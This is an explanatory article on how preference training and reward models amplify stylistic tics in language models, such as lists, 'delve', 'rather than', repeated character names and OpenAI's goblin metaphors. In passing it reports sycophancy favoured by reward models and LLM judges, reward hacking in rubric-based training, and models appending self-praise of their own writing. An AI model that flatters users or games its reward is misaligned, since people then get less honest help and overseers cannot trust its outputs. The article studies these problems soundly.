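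For structure, reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people favoured them about as often, so a developer who wants fewer lists can't attribute them to the reward model alone. People favoured the sycophantic version in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models did so slightly less often. LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favoured it in roughly 75% to 85%, so replacing a reward model with a prompted judge could make sycophancy worse.

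Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference collection used to train all four reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, this was 54.4%. Yet people rejected jargon in most of the matched pairs, where little else differed. This is probably because jargon in ordinary pairs tends to accompany something people value, such as expertise, and the reward model learns to reward both. Different people rated the training data and the matched pairs, which may also explain part of the gap. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and preference in the matched pairs averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

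When people were shown the same answer with and without padding, most chose the one without it, which weakens the simplest form of the claim that raters like filler. The reward models fitted to ordinary preference data still tended to score the padded version higher.

### Repairing the reward model with new pairs

If the fault comes from features that happen to occur together, new training pairs can separate them. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They left the preferred response unchanged, so each new pair showed the reward model a case where the response with the feature was rejected. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature.

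On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The changes differed widely between features (in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets).

| Feature | Change in how often models favour it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
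| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models favoured long responses less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved. A reward model can choose the longer response as often as people do and still choose it for different pairs. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. This could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the repair corrected for a bias the models didn't have, and they had not favoured either feature more than people did.

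The researchers also tried to correct the models' biases towards length, jargon and vagueness together. The share of pairs in which the models favoured the longer response fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The share in which they favoured the response with more jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human level. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. The researchers did not use the corrected reward models to train a language model, so the effect on a model's writing is unknown.

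### "Delve" and other words

The best-known word that language models overuse is "delve". In *PubMed*, a database of mostly biomedical research, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words of abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words whose use had risen like this without any obvious scientific cause and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human writers did. They then investigated why ChatGPT overuses these words.

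Training text was an unlikely source, because the words were much rarer in the collections checked, including Wikipedia, news and research abstracts. There was also no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own vocabulary. Llama 2 with fine-tuning and RLHF predicted ChatGPT's abstracts much better than the base model did. This suggests that the words came from the later stages of training, but the difference could reflect any feature of ChatGPT's style.

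Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without words that language models overuse. Participants showed no significant preference overall (p = 0.174), but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The study did not establish why models overuse these words.

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue almost 10,000 abstracts and counted the words. "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the instruction-tuned version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts matched for topic and length, one with many of the words that had risen and one with few, leaving out the most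 notorious ones. Raters from Africa and Southeast Asia preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 judgments.

That effect is small, and it is less certain than the reported significance test (p < 0.01) suggests, because the test treats every judgment as independent although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The study's regression, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split. Juzek and Ward conclude that human feedback "could be a primary source" of the overuse, but they did not test alternatives, such as the examples used for fine-tuning. Their data also contain a hint that an overused word can lose its appeal. In pairs where the wordier version used "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with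 54.5% in the other pairs.

### "Rather than"

In the most detailed study of a single construction, Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than", one form of the corrective contrast, in papers on natural language processing. Its frequency rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from January to September 2026. Plain alternatives did not rise with it; "instead of", for example, fell from 0.165 to 0.105.

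Recent commercial models write this way without being prompted to. The researchers gave models the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers and asked them to write the full papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, no more often than the human authors did. GPT-5.6 Sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. Three Claude models, tested on a smaller sample, used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times.

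Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses from real papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year each came from. The first annotator found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, and the second found 0% and 8.3%. The first objected to 91 uses in total and the second to 66, but they agreed on only 19 of these. The two seem to have reacted to different things, because if the second had only been more tolerant, all 66 should have been among the first annotator's 91.

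The more uses a text contains, the more likely it is to annoy a reader. If each use annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others, a text with k uses has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of annoying the reader at least once. At the first annotator's rate of 11.5% per use, that probability is 52% for a paper with six uses, the median for 2026. A rater who compares two short chatbot answers sees too few uses for repetition to matter.

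Some raters may even like these stylistic patterns. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four open preference datasets, two labelled by GPT models and two by people. They estimated how much each pattern changed the odds that a response won, after allowing for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.37 would turn an even choice into a 58% chance of winning.

| Dataset (source of labels) | "rather than" | "not only X but Y" | "X, not Y" | "not X but Y" | "instead of" |
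|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.31 |

People favoured responses containing "rather than" more than the GPT judges did. This doesn't show that people favoured the phrase itself, because careful explanations may contain more contrasts and also be better responses.

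Scoring different versions of the same sentence better isolates the effect of "rather than". The researchers took 424 sentences with a "rather than" clause from the papers and made two variants of each, one without the clause and one with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. They scored all three versions with four open reward models from 2025. The table gives the average differences in score.

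| Reward model | Original minus shortened | Neutral clause minus shortened | Original minus neutral clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

A neutral clause of the same length produced between 54% and 70% of the gain from the original clause. These newer reward models therefore still have a length bias, although part of the gain is for content that is lost when the clause is deleted. The rest of the gain is a preference for the original clause over the neutral one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.26 means winning about 56% of comparisons, and a lead of 1.13 means winning about 76%. Some of this lead may reflect the content of the original clause, because each sentence had only one neutral replacement, written by Claude Opus 5.5. In the 2019 sentences,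 only two of the four models clearly favoured the original clause over the neutral one. Three of the four also gave a larger bonus to the clauses that had annoyed the first annotator, but none did so for the clauses that had annoyed the second.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that "rather than" may be rewarded because it can make a text look honest. They single out disavowals, in which writers reject a stronger claim than the one they are making, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a mixed set of uses from real and GPT-written papers, one annotator found 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses annoying, and a second found 21% and 5% annoying. Disavowals were also more common after models had revised their papers in response to a critical review, so complaints about overclaiming may lead models to disavow claims that nobody was going to make. In samples from before and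 after revision, disavowals rose from 11% to 23% of uses of "rather than" for Claude models and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6 Sol.

An unplanned experiment supports the link with honesty. UltraFeedback gave each model a randomly chosen principle in its instructions, such as being helpful or being honest, so differences in phrasing between the groups are effects of the instruction. Compared with the helpfulness principle, the honesty principle raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15% and "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. A more specific instruction, to state a level of confidence, lowered the odds of "rather than" by 15%. However, the models date from 2023, and an instruction in a prompt may not have the same effect as a training objective.

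### A model in which the habit did not grow

The most direct test gave evidence against the explanation that preference training creates the habit of writing "rather than". The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of Tülu 3 8B after SFT, after DPO on preference pairs and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the explanation is right, the phrase should become more frequent after DPO. In papers written from 2019 abstracts, the rates at the three stages were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04 per 1,000 words. In papers written from 2026 abstracts, they were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21. Neither series shows a lasting rise, even though the Tülu 3 preference data slightly favour the phrase.

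The test is weak because the model wrote much shorter papers than the prompt requested, and each stage produced only 21 to 26 uses in total. The odds ratio of 1.09 is also lower than the ratios for human raters, so stronger preferences in other data might have a visible effect. Still, preference training alone is not enough to produce the habit, since Tülu 3 and GPT-4o both went through it without acquiring the habit.

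Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore present the link to commercial models as a conjecture. The developers of the models with high rates do not publish their preference data, and the habit could come from another stage of training, such as fine-tuning examples that already contain it. To settle the question, researchers would need a model that has the habit and a public record of its training.

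## How a slight preference becomes a widespread habit

Most of the preferences described so far are weak, but a model can still end up using a phrase in most of its responses because training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

### From a bonus to a frequency

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this happens, and its proof is short. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, π(y) the probability that the policy writes it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises

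Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Now define a target distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. When we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never above zero, and it equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the one best policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe this kind of training as moving the policy towards a target already determined by the reward, the starting model and β. If a phrase appears in half of the target's responses, perfect training will produce a model that uses it in half of its responses.

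Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of the starting model's responses and adds 0.3 to the reward of any response containing it, while the rest of the reward doesn't depend on the phrase. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with the phrase would beat an equally good one without it 57% of the time. The phrase starts with odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies these odds by about 20, as it did for the plain bread answer in the first section. This raises the odds to about 1.06, so the phrase appears in about 51% of responses.

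The result is very sensitive to β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 95.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues treat a β of 0.001 as common in practice. With that value, a reward difference of 0.1 would make one of two responses that started out equally likely more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Developers stop real training runs long before the policy reaches that target.

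Without the KL penalty, training no longer has a fixed target, but the reward still favours the phrase. In an idealised version of training, the log-probability of each response changes in proportion to its advantage. The log-odds of the phrase then rise at a constant rate set by its bonus, so training for longer has the same effect as lowering β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few outcomes to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

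*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same best policy and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every response the starting model could write keeps some probability. This is correct, but that probability can be very small. With β at 0.01, responses without the phrase would keep a combined probability of about two in a trillion.

### When every comparison is right and the reader is worse off

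The 0.3 bonus may accurately measure what raters like. Suppose the first use of the phrase is worth 0.3 points to a reader, and each later use is worth 0.1 less than the one before. The fourth use is then worth nothing, and the fifth irritates the reader. Someone who reads 20 responses from the starting model sees the phrase about once and gains 0.3. After training, the same reader sees it about ten times and loses 1.5 in total. Three or four uses would be best for this reader.

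A rater who compares two responses to one prompt hasn't yet tired of a phrase, and correctly reports that it improves the response. Someone else may judge the next prompt. The repetition bothers people who read many responses, but this doesn't show up in any single comparison. A reward model can therefore predict every rater's choice as well as possible and still train the policy to use the phrase much more often than readers would like.

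Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy helps only if raters have grown tired of the phrase. Juzek and Ward found that raters seemed to like "nuanced" less than other overused words, which hints that this can happen. Developers also need to collect the comparisons before the phrase appears in nearly every response. After that, hardly any pairs have one response with the phrase and one without, so new comparisons carry almost no information about whether raters like it.

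The names of characters in fiction are a clean example, since no name makes a story worse. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure repetition as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a collection of stories share a first name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of the N characters, this is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

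The probability averaged 7.3% across 20 models and four languages when the models wrote without special instructions. Someone who reads only one story about Elara has no reason to object to her name.

### Typicality bias

So far the argument has relied on raters liking a particular phrase. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general cause, which they call typicality bias: raters prefer familiar text. They point to findings in psychology that people come to like what they have met before, and that they tend to think text truer and better when it is easy to process. In their model, the reward for a response is

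r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y),

plus some noise. Here π₀ is the pretrained base model. Its log-probability serves as a measure of how familiar the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × e^(true quality of y / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the lead of whichever response was already ahead. Take three equally good jokes about coffee that the base model tells with these probabilities:

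| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, or no typicality bias (γ = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α equal to β (γ = 2) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| α four times β (γ = 5) | 92% | 7% | 1% |

Without typicality bias, the three jokes keep their proportions whatever β is, because equal rewards leave the relative probabilities of two responses unchanged, a point GX-Chen and colleagues also emphasise. Typicality bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should do most damage where many answers are about equally good, as in fiction and jokes.

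Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses in which both had the same correctness rating, and found that the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

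The bias looks real, but its size is harder to interpret. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so part of α could be a preference for clarity. The researchers also fitted α using the average log-probability per token, while the theory uses the log-probability of the whole response. We therefore can't predict how much variety a model should lose by putting 0.57 into the formula for γ.

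Typicality bias also explains some habits better than others, because it favours what the base model already finds likely. It does not readily explain why a rare word becomes common. The base version of Llama 3.2 that Juzek and Ward tested rarely used "underscore" as a verb, and the habit appeared only after instruction tuning. A more specific reward or some feature of the fine-tuning data probably explains that change.

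### Where the variety goes

Tülu 3 70B lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference pairs, which suggests that typicality bias in preference data was not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of the model's poems at each stage of training, scoring it as 100% minus the average similarity between responses to the same prompt. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. DPO roughly halved the remaining variety, as the typicality bias theory predicts, but about 70% of the total drop came during SFT.

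Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through post-training. Both were trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but on different data. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. They measured how much responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

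| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. DPO removed a lot of variety in one version and little in the other, where SFT had already removed most of it. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started the Instruct version from the Think version after its SFT. Still, it is evidence that the examples a model imitates can narrow its writing as much as raters' tastes can. Versions trained only with verifiable rewards, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

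Training removed many bad stories along with the unusual ones. An LLM judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The loss of variety was also more in meaning than in wording. On a set of creative writing prompts, the Think version's variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A program that counts repeated phrases would have missed most of this change, because the model was telling similar stories in different words.

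Developers increasingly take their preferences from LLM judges, which could create a feedback loop. Training might make a model's writing more predictable and also make the model favor predictable writing when it judges its successors. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that training made writing more predictable, but not that it made models favor predictable writing. They tested two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as writers and as judges at each stage of training. Measured by a base model from the other family, the stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, and nearly all of this change came at SFT. When the trained models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The study used only ten writing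 prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

Because Olmo 3's training data are open, researchers can also compare them with the model's output. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, to write a story 5,000 times each, with no further guidance. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels.

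Hamilton and Mimno then searched the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data and found one of the 11 words in only 3.8% of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. Something evidently magnified a minority pattern, but the search covered only the preferred response in each DPO pair, and without the rejected ones nobody can tell whether the preferences favoured lighthouses. The stories also answered many different requests, including some for fan fiction about existing characters, so the overall share is a poor guide to what the model learned to do when asked only to "write a story". Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they have not tested this.

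Whatever narrows a model's first answer, the model can often still produce others. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for five responses and a probability for each, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did, and for Tülu 3 after DPO it restored variety to about two thirds of the base model's level.

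Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 20 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 67% with the plain request and 56% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Zhang and colleagues' own human ratings are mixed. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the model listed five, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. For stories, listing hardly helped (2.74 and 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the rating to 3.06.

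Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined the idea with a running count of the names the model had already used. Their system has the model write a story with placeholders for the names, then asks it for several sets of names with probabilities. This step alone cut the chance of two characters sharing a name by 89% on average. Steering away from names that were frequent in earlier stories brought the reduction to 95%. A rater looking at one response lacks this record of what the model has already written.

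### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of amplification in a commercial model, in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes user-reported examples such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and a rater comparing two responses would have thought roughly the same.

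The first clear sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI began checking for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it in the check. Since the model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, and nobody pursued the matter until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a larger increase.

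This time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The Nerdy instructions told the model to be playful with language and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, so the instructions alone could have caused some of the difference. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

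OpenAI had used a reward signal to teach the model this personality. Using Codex, its coding tool, the company compared reinforcement learning responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The Nerdy reward scored the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This measures the reward directly, but it doesn't show how large the bonus was or whether the reward responded to the creatures themselves. Responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. In either case, the policy would have learned to write more goblins.

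The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without them. In the formula for the best policy, each prompt has its own distribution of responses, so a reward for one kind of prompt doesn't affect the others. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change learned on one kind can spread to others. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions with the prompt had tripled from 3% of responses to 9%, for example, mentions without it might have gone from 0.04% to 0.12%.

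OpenAI inferred from this parallel rise that the habit had transferred from the personality training. That is plausible, but the post describes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would have ruled out some other reward that favoured creatures in every kind of prompt.

OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made more common can enter the SFT data and become more common still. The company searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI reports no model trained without these examples, so how much they added to the habit is an inference.

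The effect compounds quickly in such a loop. In the earlier example, one round of training took a phrase from 5% of responses to 51%. If the next model started from 51% and were trained with the same bonus, the odds would go up by another factor of 20 and the phrase would appear in 95.5% of responses, the same result as halving β in a single round.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. It could have picked up the habit from the old reward, from the SFT examples or from both, and OpenAI's figures don't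 distinguish between these possibilities.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company therefore fell back on a prompt instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Such an instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI's post includes a command that removes it for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

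## Training against named patterns

A developer who can list the unwanted patterns can use the list in training. OpenAI did this when it filtered words for creatures out of its training data. A developer can also lower the reward whenever a listed pattern appears, or train on texts that differ mainly in whether they contain the pattern.

Ordinary rubrics give little weight to avoiding unwanted patterns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted the criteria in several collections of rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% depends on the response being correct or leaving something out. With training, responses met many more of the criteria for containing something, while their scores on the criteria for correctness or absence stayed flat or fell.

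### How large the penalty should be

The simplest penalty charges a fixed amount, λ, for each listed pattern:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × number of listed patterns in the response.

The phrase from the previous section appeared in 5% of the starting model's responses and added 0.3 to the reward. With β at 0.1, the best policy used it in 51% of responses. A penalty of λ reduces the bonus to 0.3 − λ, so the best policy now multiplies the phrase's starting odds by e^((0.3 − λ)/β).

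| Penalty λ | Share of responses with the phrase, β = 0.1 | Share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 95.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A penalty λ equal to the bonus restores the starting rate whatever β is. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the phrase's rate to 0.7%, about a seventh of the starting rate, so a developer who adds a small safety margin can easily overshoot. If people use the phrase in 2% of comparable texts, the right penalty at this β is just under 0.4. Setting it 0.1 too low gives a rate of about 5%, and setting it 0.1 too high gives about 0.7%. The margin for error shrinks in proportion to β. Without a KL penalty, hardly any fixed λ holds the phrase at an intermediate rate. If λ is slightly below the bonus, the phrase becomes more common for as long as training continues, and if λ is slightly above it, the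 phrase disappears.

The developer doesn't know the bonus, which probably also varies between prompts. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 in casual answers and 0.1 in technical ones, and half of the prompts are of each kind. A penalty of 0.3 matches the average bonus, yet at β = 0.1 the best policy uses the phrase in 28% of casual answers and 0.7% of technical ones, or 14% overall. The developer could measure the overall rate and raise the penalty λ until that rate returns to 5%, which happens at about λ = 0.425. The phrase would then still be too common in casual answers, at 10%, and too rare in technical ones, at 0.2%.

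A fixed penalty per pattern encourages shorter answers, because a 1,000-word answer with two listed patterns loses twice as much reward as a 500-word answer with one, even though the patterns are equally frequent in both. Penalizing the number of patterns per 1,000 words removes that pressure but rewards padding, since adding 500 words of filler to a 500-word answer halves the penalty.

### When the penalty has no effect

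In the first section, a penalty on "Great question!" did nothing because all four rollouts opened that way. In general, a penalty turns the advantage into

(reward − mean reward) − λ × (count − mean count),

and the second term is zero whenever all the counts are equal, however large λ is. Counting does have one merit over a yes-or-no check. If some rollouts use the phrase three times and others once, the penalty still favours the second group.

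This problem grows as the habit becomes more common. Suppose each of 16 rollouts contains the phrase independently with the same probability. When the phrase appears in 51% of responses, all 16 contain it in only about one group in 50,000. At 95.5%, this happens in 48% of groups, and at 99% in 85%. A penalty therefore works much better before a habit has taken over. A developer who starts late can first get some clean responses, for instance by telling the model to avoid the phrase when sampling some of the rollouts. Rare faults cause the opposite problem. When the phrase appears in 0.7% of responses, no rollout contains it in 89% of groups, so it helps to collect prompts that tend to trigger the fault.

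Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, can make the choice of λ irrelevant. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025), an informal preprint about training a model to write social media posts, divides this way, limits the result to between −3 and 3, and sets it to zero when the rewards hardly vary. Suppose one of 16 equally good posts contains a listed phrase. The division gives that post an advantage of −3.9, which the limit changes to −3, and gives each of the others about +0.26. These numbers are the same for a penalty of 0.01 as for a penalty of 1, because λ scales both the numerator and the denominator.

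Groups of equally scored responses are common. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a model against rubrics and found that, late in training, all eight responses earned full credit in 41.2% of groups. If a penalty on length or phrases still separates the responses in such a group, it determines the group's whole update. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales even a small penalty up to a full-size update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that GRPO has "collapse modes" that limit its reliability for teaching models to reason briefly.

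### Penalties in published training runs

The explicit penalties that developers describe tend to target faults that are unwanted at any frequency. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French developer Mistral, describes answers that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The team translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found the same language throughout. This was enough to make the model almost always follow the user's language. Training can't reduce language mixing too far, because the goal is to have none. Magistral's training also penalised length, but only near the maximum allowed, so that penalty gave the model no reason to cut padding from an ordinary answer.

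Penalties on repetition usually look only inside one response. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, uses

−1 × (1 − distinct three-token sequences / all three-token sequences).

If each word counts as a token, "It is not just about bread. It is not just about flour." contains ten three-word sequences, of which seven are distinct, so it loses 0.3. The padded bread answer from the first section repeats no three-word sequence, so it loses nothing. A model could give every user that answer's opening and closing lines without being penalized, so this penalty works much better against endless loops than against tics.

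The penalty can also multiply the reward. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in video clips. The reward didn't penalize extra words, and any of them might match the reference answer, so the model learned to list many. To correct this, the paper multiplied the accuracy reward by a factor that depends on how many emotion words the model gives and how many the reference contains. Unlike subtraction, multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't push a correct but wordy answer below a short wrong one. If the correct answer scores 0.4 and the wrong one scores 0, subtracting 0.5 from the correct answer for its length would reverse their order.

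A developer can also write the pattern into a judge's instructions. According to DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, Kimi K2 learned subjective tasks by comparing its own outputs under rubrics that included rules against opening praise and self-justification. A judge with such a rule could catch empty openings that a search for fixed phrases misses. *Writing-Zero* (2025) measured self-justification in models trained for creative writing, which had begun to append explanations of why their own text was good. With an ordinary reward model, these explanations averaged 417 units of length in responses averaging 1,872, compared with 125 in responses averaging 1,251 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

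Changing the main reward sometimes also reduces a writing habit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repeated phrases in the writing of a small Qwen model. The repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 with the usual rubric training, but fell to 7.52 with a method that introduced the criteria in stages and compared responses in pairs.

All explicit penalties depend on a list of patterns, and popular lists are often out of date or wrong for the model being trained. *SlopBench* counts well-known signs of machine writing, such as "delve", "circle back" and "as an AI". The typical model used six classes of these signs no more often than the human texts did in any domain where the benchmark scored them, so penalising those patterns would change little. Baldo and colleagues avoid a fixed list by having a language model propose new penalties during training, while the Antislop project derives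 a separate list for each model before training.

### Finding a model's own patterns

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) start by having a model answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit. A program counts the words, and the sequences of two or three words that remain after it drops common words such as "the". It divides each pattern's frequency in the model's answers by its frequency in human text, as in Boggia's index.

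In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" (from phrases such as "her heart hammered against her ribs") was 1,192 times as frequent. The lists of the most overused patterns were similar within a model family and differed between families, but some patterns were common across families. Among 67 models, "flickered" was on the list for 98.5%, and "voice barely whisper" for 68.7%.

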